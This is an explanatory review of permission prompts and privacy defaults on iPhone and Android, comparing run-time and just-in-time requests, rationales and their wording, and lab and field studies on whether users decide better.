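# Just-in-time consent and privacy defaults in mobile and AI products: do users make better decisions?

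## What permission requests and defaults are, and how to judge a privacy decision

A permission request, or prompt, is a dialog that asks the user to allow or refuse some access or action. A default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. Phones, websites and AI products protect personal data mainly through permission requests and defaults. Companies have redesigned both many times, generally with the stated aim of giving people more control over their data. It is hard to establish whether people decide better as a result, because a new design can change what they choose without making the choices better for them.

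A user might share only her approximate location with a map app, which is enough to show the right part of town. Turn-by-turn directions need her exact position, so when she taps the button for directions, a dialog asks whether the app may have it. According to WWDC Notes, a community site that summarizes Apple's developer sessions, Apple Maps requests precise location this way, for one occasion and as close as possible to the moment when the directions start.

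This scene illustrates most of the field's terms. A just-in-time request appears when the app needs the data, rather than at sign-up. The rationale is the app's explanation for the request. Under ask on first use, the phone asks once and applies the answer to later accesses. Until she answers, the app does not have her exact position. This is a conservative default, meaning one that shares or permits less. It is also opt-in, since the data use stays off until she agrees. Under opt-out, the app would have her exact position from the start, and she would have to object to stop it. The choice architecture includes the order and wording of the buttons, the effort each answer takes, and the default. The grant rate is the share of permission requests that users allow.

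### From installation screens to run-time requests

In the early years of smartphones, Android showed permission warnings when a user installed an app, while Apple's iOS showed dialogs as the app ran. *How To Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) counted 124 permissions in Android's warnings and only two in iOS's dialogs. An Android user had to approve everything on an app's list or abandon the installation.

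Installation warnings are easy to build, and a platform can use them for any permission, including one that an app will need later when nobody is there to approve it. But they appear at a bad moment, when the person wants the app and the list is in the way. The list also looks much like the previous one and like a licence agreement, which people have long since learned to skip. In the slides for their talk, Felt and colleagues cited a study in which 42% of participants had never noticed Android's permissions. Others misread them and believed that an app would have to ask again before using what they had approved.

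Android 6.0, released in 2015, dropped this model for the permissions Google classifies as "dangerous", which give an app access to private data or control over the device. Apps must now request these while running. The system still grants "normal" permissions, which carry little risk, at installation without a prompt.

A run-time request need not be a just-in-time request, though people often confuse the two. Android leaves the timing to the app, which may ask at launch or when the user reaches a feature. Google's *Permissions on Android*, an overview for developers, advises them to ask as late as possible. For example, an app that can send voice messages should wait until the user has opened the messaging screen and pressed the button to record one. Developers can ignore this advice. An app that shows four dialogs in a row at launch complies with the run-time model but brings back much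 of what was wrong with the old list, because the user again has to decide before she knows what the access is for.

The platforms also differ in where developers explain why they want a permission. Apple shows the developer's explanation inside the system dialog and requires one from every app that requests location. Android's system dialog names the permission but not the reason for it. A developer who wants to give a reason has to do so on a separate screen beforehand, according to Google's *Request runtime permissions*.

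### What a request offers today

Permission dialogs used to offer only yes or no, but today's also let the user limit how long an app has access, how exact the data are and how much of a collection the app can see. The location labels below come from Apple's *requestWhenInUseAuthorization()*, the reference page for the iPhone's location request, and Google's *Test your app's location workflows*. The comparison of the two layouts comes from *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026), an experiment by two Google researchers.

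| What the user can choose | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Location on this occasion only | "Allow Once" | "Only this time" |
| Location whenever the app is in use | "Allow While Using App" | "While using the app" |
| No location | "Don't Allow" | "Don't allow" |
| Exact or rough position | A toggle in a corner of the dialog | "Precise" and "Approximate", side by side |

Similar permission options work differently on iPhone and Android. On an iPhone, "Allow While Using App" never expires. "Allow Once" lapses when the app is no longer in use, and the app may then ask again. After "Don't Allow", the app cannot ask again. On Android, an app can ask again after a first refusal, but since Android 11 a second refusal is permanent. Google warns developers about this, because an app that asks at a bad moment can lose the ability to ask at a good one. Android's "Only this time" gives the app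 access while it is on screen and for a short period after. The dialog returns when the user next opens the app and a feature needs the data.

Some protections work without asking the user anything. As a conservative default, Android revokes an app's sensitive permissions if nobody has used the app for a few months. Since Android 10, access to location in the background, when the app is off screen, has been a separate permission. The first time an app uses it, the phone reminds the user that she allowed it.

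According to Google's *Request location permissions*, an "approximate" location covers about 3 square kilometres, while a "precise" one is usually accurate to within 50 metres, and sometimes to within a few metres. A fixed area protects people unevenly, since one that holds thousands of residents in a city may hold only a handful in the countryside, so Google began to scale the area to population density with Android 17. Precise location is the default on both iPhone and Android, according to Berke and Johnson. iPhone users who want to share less have to notice a toggle, whereas Android's dialog shows the two options side by side. People tend to keep a preselected option, so this difference in layout may matter a good deal.

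Users can give an app access to only part of their photo library. Apple introduced this option in iOS 14, and MacRumors' *iOS 14 Privacy* (2020) reported that the dialog in the test version let users select photos, allow access to all of them, or refuse. Google added a comparable feature, Selected Photos Access, in Android 14, and lets users change their selection later. Both companies also offer a way to share photos without a permission dialog. Apple's *PhotosUI*, a toolkit for developers, includes a photo picker that runs in a window controlled by the system. Users can browse their whole library there, and the app receives only the pictures they pick.

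### Choosing between a dialog, a button and no question at all

The picker is an example of an idea that Felt and colleagues worked out in 2012. They argued that a platform should choose a mechanism for each permission instead of using the same one for everything. They reasoned that people have limited attention and click through a warning unread once they have seen it often enough, so each needless prompt makes the necessary ones less effective. They ranked four mechanisms by how much attention each requires.

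An automatic grant requires no action from the user. The app declares the permission, the system grants it, and a record lets the user find out later which app did what. The next option is trusted UI, the authors' term for a button or picker that sits inside the app but belongs to the operating system, so that the app cannot fake a tap. The user gives permission by doing something she already wanted to do. A run-time dialog interrupts her, and so does an installation warning, which appears when she knows less. The authors keep installation warnings as a last resort.

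To place a permission, the designer works through up to five questions and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant it automatically.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be a mere annoyance? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Did the user start the action? If so, use a trusted button or picker.
4. Can the user alter the action, for instance by choosing a few items out of many? If so, use a trusted button or picker.
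5. Does the action have to work without the user's immediate approval? If not, show a run-time dialog. If it does, use an installation warning.

The first question settles the case of changing the wallpaper. An unwanted wallpaper is only a nuisance, and the phone's owner can reverse it in seconds, so the system should grant the permission. In the proposed design, it would also show which app last changed the picture, next to a button that restores the old one. Android does grant the permission without a prompt, and Google uses it as its example of a "normal" permission, the type that apps receive this way.

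Attaching a photo to a message reaches the third question. The answer to the first is no, because nobody can take back a picture once an app has copied it. The answer to the second is also no, because a leaked photo can do real harm. At the third, the user has tapped "attach", so the procedure ends with a photo picker. The user has to choose a picture anyway, so the permission adds no extra step.

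Contacts are harder, because "reading contacts" covers several different activities. When a user taps "invite a friend", she has started the action and wants one name, so the app should use a contact picker. A spam blocker needs the whole address book, because it checks every incoming call and would block any contact she left out. The caller, rather than the user, triggers that check, so the designer moves to the fifth question, whether the check must work without her approval at that moment. It must, because the phone may ring while she is asleep, and the procedure therefore prescribes an installation warning. Android today uses a run-time dialog instead and applies the answer to later calls, so the user still approves in advance, but at a better moment.

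The questions also work badly when a user taps "find my friends on this service." The user started the action, which suggests using a picker, but picking friends one at a time defeats the purpose. Who started an action does not determine how much data it needs. The paper describes the same limit with cameras. A trusted shutter button fails for a cycling app that takes pictures at intervals along a ride, and for an app that shows a sepia filter before the user has pressed anything.

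Felt and colleagues applied the procedure to 83 smartphone permissions, using a survey of 3,115 smartphone users to decide which abuses count as mere annoyances. They assigned automatic grants to 55% of the permissions, trusted buttons or pickers to 23%, run-time dialogs to 16% and installation warnings to 6%. They then manually reviewed the twenty most popular free iPhone apps and estimated that a user would see an average of 0.25 dialogs per app, and never more than one. This is good evidence that a platform can work with few interruptions. They did not test whether people make better decisions under such a system, and called for research on that question.

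They also warned that when a platform offers both a trusted picker and a broad permission for the same purpose, many developers take the broad permission, either because they want to design their own screens or because they have never heard of the picker. They proposed making the broad permission more burdensome to use, and Google's app store has moved towards that. Since May 2025, apps have been allowed to request access to all photos and videos only if a picker cannot support their core function, according to Google's *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*. Google will restrict access to contacts next. Walker (2026) wrote in *Contact Picker*, a post for Android developers, that the older contacts permission often gave apps more data than they needed. Under Google's policy, inviting a friend or sharing a file will generally no longer justify that permission,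 but developers may apply to use it for purposes such as friend matching, backup and call screening.

Apple's *CoreLocationUI* describes a trusted button that gives an app the user's location once. Android 17 adds a similar button for tasks such as finding a nearby shop. Developers can change the Android button's colours and shape and choose its label from a fixed list, but they cannot change the icon, so that users can recognise it everywhere. According to Google, apps built for Android 17 or later must use the button for one-off requests for precise location from 27 January 2027, when the contacts rule also takes effect. Apps that track location continuously, such as navigation or fitness apps, can still apply for the ordinary permission.

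### Why one person allows one app and refuses another

How to ask for permission is a separate question from what the answer should be. For the second question, much privacy research relies on contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where what is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting. For example, patients tell doctors things that they would not tell an employer. Nobody objects if a doctor passes this information to a specialist, but passing it to the employer violates the patient's privacy, even though the information is the same and the patient gave it freely.

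Researchers who apply the theory usually describe a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow objectionable. Passengers expect a ride-hailing app to send their position to the driver who is coming to pick them up. If the app sends the same position to a data broker, the recipient and the terms have changed. The first feature matters when an app requests access to an address book, because the person who taps "Allow" is deciding about telephone numbers that belong to other people, who gave them to her for their own reasons.

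So someone who allows location to one app and refuses it to another may be consistent. In Berke and Johnson's study, people's choices varied with how much each app needed their location. The study recruited 2,579 American Android users online and showed each of them location requests from three imaginary apps: a wallpaper app that did not need location, a local news app that needed only the area, and a ride-sharing app that worked better with an exact position. Of these users, 42.9% refused the wallpaper app, 16.9% refused the news app and 2.4% refused the ride-sharing app. Among those who allowed access, 90.7% gave the ride-sharing app their precise location, while 71.3% gave the news app only an approximate one.

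People generally shared more when the service had more use for the data. However, the apps were imaginary, and participants' choices in the survey had no consequences. Everyone also saw the ride service last, so the order could explain some of the difference. Even the wallpaper app got location from 57% of participants, and about a third of those participants shared their precise location. The researchers call this concerning, with some reason, but they did not ask participants why they shared it.

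Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity works best where norms are old and widely shared, as in medicine. New products often have no settled norms, and people may come to expect a practice just because every app follows it. The theory favors established norms by default but allows a new practice to replace them if it better serves the purposes of the setting, which leaves plenty of room for argument. The theory also judges information flows, whereas a permission request records one person's decision. That person may have sound reasons to accept a flow that most people would find improper, or to refuse one that nearly everyone thinks is fine.

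### Five tests of a better decision

A researcher needs a standard to judge whether a new design has improved decisions. There are at least five, which measure different things and do not always give the same result.

One criterion is whether the person understands what she is allowing, to whom and for how long. Researchers can test this with a few questions afterwards. Judging by their choices, Berke and Johnson's participants understood the difference between precise and approximate location well, but only 32% could identify the reason the ride service had just given them, or say correctly that it had given none. Understanding is desirable, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome, because people can reach sensible answers by rule of thumb and can still make mistakes after reading every word.

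A privacy decision can also be judged by whether it matches the person's stated preference. Researchers ask people what they want when no app is requesting permission, and compare the answers with what they choose when one is. The two often differ, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. In a 2013 survey of more than 2,000 Americans by Leon and colleagues, which Berke and Johnson cite, 4% were willing to share their precise current location with online advertisers, and a little over 20% were willing to share their approximate location. Berke and Johnson told 302 of their own participants that the wallpaper app would use location partly to optimise its advertising. Of these, 17.9% allowed precise location and another 40.1% allowed approximate location.

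The comparison is loose, since the two studies questioned different people in different words thirteen years apart. Still, the gap is large and could have several explanations. Perhaps people overstate their concern in surveys, where choosing privacy means giving nothing up, and their taps show what they really want. Perhaps they tapped without reading, in which case the taps show very little. Or they may dislike the data flow but give in anyway: Berke and Johnson also cite a 2017 field study in which Bonné and colleagues found that Android users grant most requests, including some that make them uncomfortable. A design that brings behaviour into line with survey answers makes people worse off if the first explanation is right, but helps them if either of the others is. Neither the survey answer nor the tap can be assumed to reflect the true preference, and researchers who rely on either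 should have some reason for trusting it.

Judging a decision by the user's later satisfaction or regret avoids part of this difficulty, because she evaluates it herself after living with it. But she can regret only what she finds out about, so someone whose app sells her location data without her knowledge may be content. Features that show users past access make this test more informative. Examples are Android's reminder about background access and the indicator in Android 17 that lets a user see which apps have recently used her location.

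Judging the actual data flow requires checking what the app collects and where it sends it. Refusing a permission doesn't protect users if the app gets the same information another way, and limiting a permission does little if the recipient passes the data on. Sanfilippo and colleagues (2020), whose work Berke and Johnson summarise, examined popular weather apps and found that many collected location in ways that broke their own privacy policies, and that many did not identify the third parties that received it. Google's app-store policy *Minimum Scope* forbids apps to request location solely for advertising or analytics, and forbids any sale of device location. Such rules offer some protection, but only inspecting the apps can show whether they comply.

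The last standard is net benefit after the cost of deciding. Reading and thinking take time, so a better answer may not be worth what it costs to reach. If *p* is the chance that careful reading changes the answer for the better, *v* the value of the better answer and *c* the cost of the reading, then careful reading pays when

*p* × *v* > *c*.

In an invented example, a user values her time at $20 an hour, so spending 15 seconds reading a prompt costs her about 8 cents. If reading improves one answer in five and a better answer is worth 10 cents to her, the expected gain is 2 cents, and she is better off skipping the prompt. If a better answer is worth a dollar, the expected gain is 20 cents and she should read it. Skipping a prompt can therefore be rational, and a design that forces everyone to read every prompt could leave people worse off even if their answers improve. The value of a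 better answer, *v*, is hard to estimate because the harm from a leak of personal data may come years later or not at all.

These tests can conflict. Suppose two people install weather apps, and both have told a survey that advertisers should not know where they are. The first reads the location request, understands it and taps "Don't Allow". His app still works out his city from his internet address and passes it to an advertising company, and he has to type in the name of his town every morning. The second is in a hurry and taps "Allow While Using App" without reading the request. Her app sends her location only to a forecasting service. He does better on understanding and on consistency with his survey answer, while she does better on the actual data flow and on net benefit. Both are satisfied when a researcher asks them a month later.

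For the same reason, a fall in the grant rate does not show that decisions have improved. Imagine 100 users of the map app, of whom 70 would want to share their location if they thought it over and 30 would not. Under the first design, 80 allow access, of whom 65 want to share and 15 do not. That makes 20 mistakes, because 15 people share against their wishes and 5 refuse even though they want directions. A second design with a more alarming dialog lowers the grant rate to 60%, but all 20 people it deters wanted to share. The same 15 people still share against their wishes and 25 now go without directions they wanted, so the mistakes double to 40. Under a third design, 80 people again allow access, but they now include all 70 who want to share and only 10 who do not. This design produces 10 mistakes, half as many as the first, but a study that recorded only the grant rate would show no effect.

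## Experiments on when to ask and how to explain

Developers are advised to request a permission when the user reaches the feature that needs it, and to explain why the app needs the data. An app can do one without the other, so it helps to know which does more good. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) tested both at once in *Explanation Beats Context*, recording whether people allowed the request and how they rated their own decisions.

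### Timing against explanation

The researchers first examined how developers ask for permissions. Their software ran nearly 8,000 free Android apps from the top of Google's charts and found 2,569 permission requests. Of these, 70% appeared at launch, and only 16% came with a rationale. About half of the rationales gave a reason, while the others merely stated that the app needed the permission to "function properly" or something similar. The 70% figure is probably too high, because the software could not get past many login screens and so probably missed requests that appear later in an app's use.

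The team then built clickable mock-ups of 30 real apps, each in four versions. The app requested access either at launch or just in time ("in context" in the paper), with or without a rationale. All the rationales followed the same pattern: the app requires access to a named resource for a named purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops or blocking harassing calls.

The 473 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each tried four apps in random order, each in a different version. Before opening an app, participants read its description and received a goal, such as holding a conference call with colleagues. They clicked through the mock-up until the permission dialog appeared, then stated in a questionnaire whether they would allow the access. This produced 1,824 answers.

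Participants also rated each decision on seven-point scales adapted from health psychology, where patients use them to evaluate a choice of treatment. The scales measured whether participants felt they had enough information, how satisfied they were with the decision, and whether they felt free to make it. Another scale measured how clear they found the app's reason for requesting access.

The table compares three of the versions with the fourth, a request at launch without a rationale. The lower rows show differences in points on the seven-point scales. Elbitar and colleagues report the lowest and highest grant rates, 74% and 92%. The other grant rates and the scale values in the last column are derived from their coefficients.

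| | In context, no rationale | At launch, with rationale | In context, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant rate (74% at launch without a rationale) | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Feeling informed | +0.30 | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| Satisfaction | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Perceived control | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Clarity of purpose | +0.36 | +0.93 | +0.92 |

The coefficients for granting a request are odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who allow a request for each person who refuses it, so a grant rate of 74% means odds of about 2.9 to 1. Asking in context multiplied the odds by 1.48, and including a rationale multiplied them by 2.73. Doing both gives odds of 2.92 × 1.48 × 2.73, or about 11.8 to 1, a grant rate of 92%.

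Giving a rationale improved users' ratings more than asking in context did. Asking in context made people feel better informed and clearer about the purpose when the request had no rationale, but timing made no significant difference to either rating when it had one. Satisfaction rose only when a request at launch included a rationale, and neither rationale nor timing significantly affected perceived control.

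This is why the authors conclude that explanation matters more than timing. A user who has just tapped a record button can guess why an app requests microphone access. At launch she has little context, but a sentence of explanation can supply the reason. With that explanation in place, asking in context still raises the grant rate, but this mainly benefits the developer. Google recommends a rationale where the purpose of a permission is unclear. The authors propose one for every request, arguing that developers cannot judge what will be unclear to other people.

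The experiment probably underestimates the effect of timing, though, because participants had far more context for a request at launch than they would on a real phone. They knew their goal before they opened the app, and the researchers had already asked them whether they expected it to request that permission. The authors acknowledge that this may have primed people, and compare it to checking an app's permissions in the store before installing it.

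A higher grant rate is not clearly good for users either. Participants who said they would allow access felt better informed than those who refused (by 0.44 points), but less satisfied (by 0.57) and less in control (by 0.30). Differences between individuals accounted for 49% of the variation in decisions, and the paper suggests letting users choose in their phone's settings when apps should ask and whether to show rationales.

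### What the wording changes

The 2021 experiment used a single sentence pattern, but real rationales vary much more. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) classified 720 rationale sentences from Android apps and found that 58% named a specific function, 12% were vague and 30% mentioned no function at all.

The researchers combined the recurring elements into 320 wordings. The request could be demanding ("You need to allow"), polite ("We would like") or impersonal ("permission is needed"). It could name a purpose, such as scanning documents, or state only that the app needed access to work correctly. It could describe what the permission makes possible or what the user loses without it. Some versions added a promise, a reminder or a reference to the privacy policy. The 960 participants, from 31 countries, each read four rationales, one for each of camera, location, microphone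 and storage. The rationales were shown as still images rather than in clickable apps, and all had the same layout, so the results concern wording and not visual design.

Naming a specific purpose made people feel slightly better informed (by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale) and slightly more satisfied (by 0.07), but had no significant effect on whether they allowed access. People were also a little more satisfied with sentences about what they would lose. The polite wording "We would like" reduced the odds that people allowed access by 29% compared with the impersonal version. The authors suspect that politeness makes a permission look optional. If so, the polite wording was more accurate, because people were free to refuse.

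The extra sentences had larger effects. The strongest was the promise "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone," which multiplied the odds of a grant by 1.43, enough to raise the grant rate for the plainest rationale from about 64% to about 72%. It also made people feel 0.24 points better informed and 0.17 points more in control. A reminder that they could change the permission later multiplied the odds by 1.28 and made them feel 0.13 points more in control. Referring people to the privacy policy on the developer's website did not change their decisions, but it made them feel 0.11 points better informed.

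### Facts that people find helpful and facts that change their answers

Developers write the rationales for permission requests, and they generally want the user to agree. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) looked at facts that the phone's operating system could supply instead. They interviewed 20 smartphone users about their concerns and drew five kinds of information from the answers. They took a sixth, the share of other users who had granted the permission, from earlier research.

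They then surveyed 1,200 people, half on Android and half on iPhone. Each person saw permission requests from three imaginary apps: a restaurant guide (contacts), a ride-sharing service (calendar) and a utility company's app (location). Participants decided whether to allow each request, first with the ordinary dialog and again after the researchers had added one fact, either favourable or unfavourable to the app. They then rated how helpful the fact was, from −2 to +2. The table shows the results for unfavourable facts. The last column is a simple average over the three apps and two platforms.

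| Unfavourable fact | Helpfulness | Share of those allowing who switched to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The app accesses the data when not in use | 1.26 | 34% |
| The app lacks privacy and security certificates | 1.19 | 36% |
| The app has a rating of 2.1 | 1.14 | 44% |
| Thirteen reviews concern this permission | 0.81 | 38% |
| The app transmits and stores the data | 0.54 | 21% |
| Only 10% of users granted the permission | 0.35 | 39% |

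People rated background access the most helpful information and other users' grant rate the least helpful, and the same was true of the favourable versions (1.06 and 0.09). Shen and colleagues suggest that people decide according to their own needs, which may differ from other people's. Yet the low grant rate changed at least as many answers as background access did, so the helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to how much each fact influenced people. A high grant rate had less effect than a low one. Being told that 90% of users had granted the permission persuaded nobody in three of the six groups, and at most 18% in the others.

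Unfavourable facts generally changed more answers than favourable ones. Eight people even withdrew the utility app's access to their location after learning that it did not use location in the background, or did not transmit or store it, perhaps because the message made them think of the risk.

These figures are rough, because each average combines six groups of at most a few dozen people. The survey also had no group that answered twice without seeing a new fact. Some participants may have changed their answer simply because the researchers asked again and pointed to a reason.

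### Informing or persuading

A rationale informs people if it gives them more accurate beliefs about a request and they answer accordingly, and it persuades them if it makes them more willing to agree whether or not the request deserves it. Either effect can raise the grant rate and lead people to report feeling better informed, so researchers need another measure to distinguish them.

One such test is to give users an empty rationale, which has the form of an explanation but no content. If it raises the grant rate as much as a real explanation does, the content is not what makes people agree. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel came closest to running this test. Users did not grant a significantly larger share of permissions when given a specific purpose than when told only that the app needed access to work correctly. Every version included a rationale, so they could not compare the vague one with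 none at all. But they cite a 2014 study by Tan and colleagues as evidence that explanations tend to raise grant rates whether or not they are meaningful.

The message that mentioned a privacy policy said even less, with no facts about the app and no link, yet it raised the feeling of being informed about two-thirds as much as naming a specific purpose did. The effect was barely statistically significant and, according to the paper, participants may have assumed they could look up the policy in real life. Still, the result is a reason not to treat this scale as a measure of what people know.

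None of these studies ran the more demanding test of a false rationale. Researchers could do this by attaching the same promise to an app that keeps it and to one that breaks it, and giving participants some way to tell the two apart. Participants accepted, without proof, the promise that no data would leave the phone, but the app existed only as a picture, so the promise was neither true nor false. The authors want developers to use such a promise only if they keep it, and want app stores to check.

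Comprehension checks are easier to run, and two of the studies included some form of them. Elbitar and colleagues asked participants to recall the rationale they had just seen. Of 899 answers, 49% were at least partly right and 45% were unrelated to the rationale. When the researchers repeated their analysis with only the people who had recalled at least one rationale, the effects held, and rationales now also raised perceived control. So inattentive participants did not produce the results. A comparison with the people who remembered nothing would be more telling, because if a rationale made them just as ready to agree, its content could hardly be the reason. The paper does not report that comparison, and its clarity scale measures whether people think they know the purpose, not whether they are right.

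In a separate survey, Shen and colleagues showed 359 people four permission dialogs each and asked what the app could do if the permission were granted. Only 6.1% answered all four correctly. Over a third of those asked about the camera permission thought it also let an app read stored pictures and videos, and about three-quarters of those asked about Android's phone permission did not know it gave access to the device's unique identifier. People score much better when the question is looser. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a survey of app users and interviews with developers, 87.7% of the users could explain what permissions do in general.

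The 1,200 people in the larger survey answered similar questions about the permissions they had just decided on. Among Android users, 58% of those who understood the calendar permission had allowed it at first, compared with 66% of those who did not. For location, the figures were 74% and 83%. The iPhone results were similar, though only the calendar difference was significant, and contacts showed no clear difference on either platform. Understanding a permission was thus associated with granting it less often, whereas rationales lead users to grant permissions more often.

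That contrast suggests, but does not prove, that rationales merely persuade. Knowing what a permission covers is different from knowing why an app requests it, and a person could sensibly agree after learning the purpose from a rationale. Cautious people may also read more and refuse more, in which case their knowledge did not cause the refusals.

The most direct test of a rationale is whether it helps people tell justified requests from unjustified ones. An informative rationale should raise the grant rate for justified requests and lower it for unjustified ones, whereas a persuasive one would raise both. The researchers could not test this with the 30 mock-ups because they had chosen a reasonable purpose for every request, so no participant saw a request that a well-informed person clearly ought to refuse.

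Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, went through 600 real Chinese apps by hand while monitoring which parts of the code read sensitive data. Of 873 explanations, 28% left out some use of the data, particularly by other companies' software inside the app. For example, a navigation app said it used location for route planning and finding nearby vehicles, but an advertising component from ByteDance was also reading it. A user could recall that explanation perfectly, find it clear and feel well informed without knowing about the advertising, so the explanation would score well on all the ratings used in the experiments.

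Wang and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites explanations, and 30 people judged the new text clearer in 127 of 150 comparisons. The researchers did not test what readers understood or whether they decided differently.

Users are easier to persuade when they are confused about who wrote a rationale. In the 2021 mock-up experiment, 37% of participants attributed the rationale to the operating system, and in the survey of 359 people, 55% of the iPhone users did not know that developers write the explanations in Apple's dialogs. Such users may mistake a developer's request for a neutral statement by Apple or Google. Labelling the explanation with the app's name, as Elbitar and colleagues propose, would be a simple remedy.

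Rationales probably do some of both. Most people in the 2021 experiment received a true and relevant sentence, and at least some of them probably learned something from it. But no study has shown that rationales lead people to refuse requests they should refuse, and the promise and the privacy-policy sentence show that people can easily feel informed without learning anything they could check.

### What mock-up apps leave out

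All the decisions in these experiments were hypothetical. Participants put none of their own contacts or location data at risk, and they lost nothing by refusing because they had no real need for the app. This could bias the results in either direction. People may agree more readily when no data will leave their phones, or refuse more readily when they do not want the service. Comparisons between versions may still hold, since the problem affects every version, but a grant rate of 92% does not predict how often people would agree on their own phones.

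Participants were also more attentive than ordinary users. Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel told people to read each message carefully before deciding. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers excluded 225 of 698 volunteers under screening rules that included an attention check. Small differences in wording may have no effect when people tap without reading.

The mock-up experiment also doesn't account for habit. Each participant answered four requests in about 15 minutes, whereas phone owners answer them for years, and a rationale that works when it is new may not work the fiftieth time. On Android, the explanation sits outside the system dialog, so giving a rationale for every request would often mean an extra screen to dismiss. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for research on how often to show rationales.

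Finally, the experiments gave people apps that they had not chosen. In *From Discovery to Decisions*, Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American Android users about the whole path from needing an app to answering its first permission request. They divided the path into discovering an app, comparing alternatives, installing one and deciding on permissions. The study did not compare experimental conditions.

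Eighteen of the 19 participants skipped the label in Google's store that summarizes an app's data practices, because they overlooked it or found it too dense. Fifteen routinely checked reviews, ratings or download counts. When an app requested a permission, 14 considered whether the access made sense for that kind of app, and 11 accepted access the app needed to work, even if they had misgivings. Seven were willing to grant permissions in return for coupons, points or other rewards.

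Riyadh and colleagues argue that many users have in effect decided before the request appears. Someone who installs an app on a friend's recommendation already trusts it, and a parent who needs the app of a child's sports team has little choice. The researchers suggest that the effects of timing and wording in earlier experiments may depend on how people came to the app. Their evidence is nineteen recollections, which cannot establish this, and people who explain old decisions may supply reasons they did not have at the time. But an experiment that assigns participants an app cannot rule it out either. Such an experiment also removes the option of deleting the app, as one interviewee did when the app for an ear-cleaning camera asked for her contacts.

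## What people allow and refuse on their own phones

Field studies record decisions on phones that people use every day, so they avoid the main weaknesses of the mock-up experiments. In the two largest field studies, people allowed about five out of six requests. But when researchers asked about individual accesses, including those in the background, people objected to about a third of them.

### What apps did before Android asked

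Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied Android when it still listed permissions at installation. They recruited 36 people through Craigslist without mentioning privacy, and lent them phones with a modified version of Android that logged each time an app used a permission. Participants used these as their main phones for a week, with their own apps.

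The phones logged 27 million accesses, or over 100,000 per person per day. Many were only apps checking whether the phone was online, which Facebook's app did almost five times a second at its peak. During 75% of all accesses the user had no sign that the app was running, and during 60% the screen was off. Android's GPS icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, because apps mostly worked out the position from mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks.

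At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as location or text messages. Participants would have blocked 149 of these 423 accesses (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. In about half of the 149 cases, they thought the app did not need the data for what it was doing. One participant wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

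The 35% applies to a varied sample that the researchers picked from the sensitive accesses, not to all 27 million. Blocking was also hypothetical, so participants never found out whether the app would have stopped working. Deciding how often to ask is hard. In the logs, apps used the 12 sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour per person, far too often for a prompt each time. But the researchers also rejected asking only the first time, as iPhones did, because most later accesses happened out of the user's sight.

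### What people answered when Android began to ask

Android adopted ask-on-first-use permissions in version 6.0. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, followed 157 Americans for six weeks on their own phones. An app recorded each permission decision and often asked for the reasons straight afterwards. The researchers told participants the study was about how people use apps, and did not mention privacy until the final survey.

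Participants allowed access in 84% of their 2,676 decisions. About half refused at least once, and women refused about twice as often as men (20% compared with 11%). The table shows participants' most common reasons, and also includes wanting to get rid of the dialog. Participants could give more than one reason.

| Reason for allowing | Share of grants | Reason for refusing | Share of refusals |
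|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a feature that needs the permission | 68% | The app should not need it | 41% |
| Trusts the developer | 32% | The app should still work without it | 40% |
| The app will not work otherwise | 24% | Can still allow it later | 40% |
| Has nothing to hide | 18% | Does not use the feature | 35% |
| Wanted the dialog to go away | 10% | Wanted the dialog to go away | 13% |

Immediately after allowing access, participants said in 10% of cases that they minded giving it. In the final survey, which asked about permissions their apps already had, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions and only slightly comfortable with another 15%.

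This may not be regret, because the two questions were different. The first named the permission, such as "storage", while the second described the data, such as the pictures on the phone. The second also covered apps installed before the study and did not tell participants that the app already had access. Participants were most uncomfortable with storage access and least uncomfortable with location access. This fits the researchers' explanation that people had not always understood what they were allowing, since "storage" does not obviously mean photos.

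### Expected and unexpected requests

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, ran a similar study in ten countries and regions. They recruited participants through online advertisements and paid them $10 to keep a monitoring app on their phones for 30 days. The published paper covers 1,719 people, and Cao's 2020 thesis, an earlier version, covers 1,780. Between November 2019 and May 2020, participants made 36,152 decisions and refused 16.7% of requests, almost the same share as in 2017.

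The refusal rates for individual permissions changed more. These are the figures that Cao and colleagues compare for American participants:

| Permission | Refused in the 2017 study | Refused in 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 10% | 21.7% |
| Text messages | 10% | 15.6% |
| Phone | 19% | 12.6% |
| Location | 15% | 8.5% |
| Camera | 15% | 11% |

Some of these changes may not be real, because the two studies recruited people differently and Bonné and colleagues recorded fewer than 15 refusals each for calendar and text messages. In both studies, people refused microphone access most often. Across all ten countries, they refused it 30% of the time, compared with 12% for storage.

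After a decision, the app often asked whether the participant had expected the request. People refused 12.2% of the requests they expected and 26.9% of those they did not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for country, type of permission, attitudes to privacy and other factors.

When people installed an app, they were bad at predicting which permissions it would request, mostly because they expected permissions that the app never requested. Using the app helped. In about a quarter of the cases where the researchers had answers from both installation and the time of the request, people had not expected the request at installation but did by the time it appeared. This is some evidence for just-in-time requests, since people know more about an app once they have started using it.

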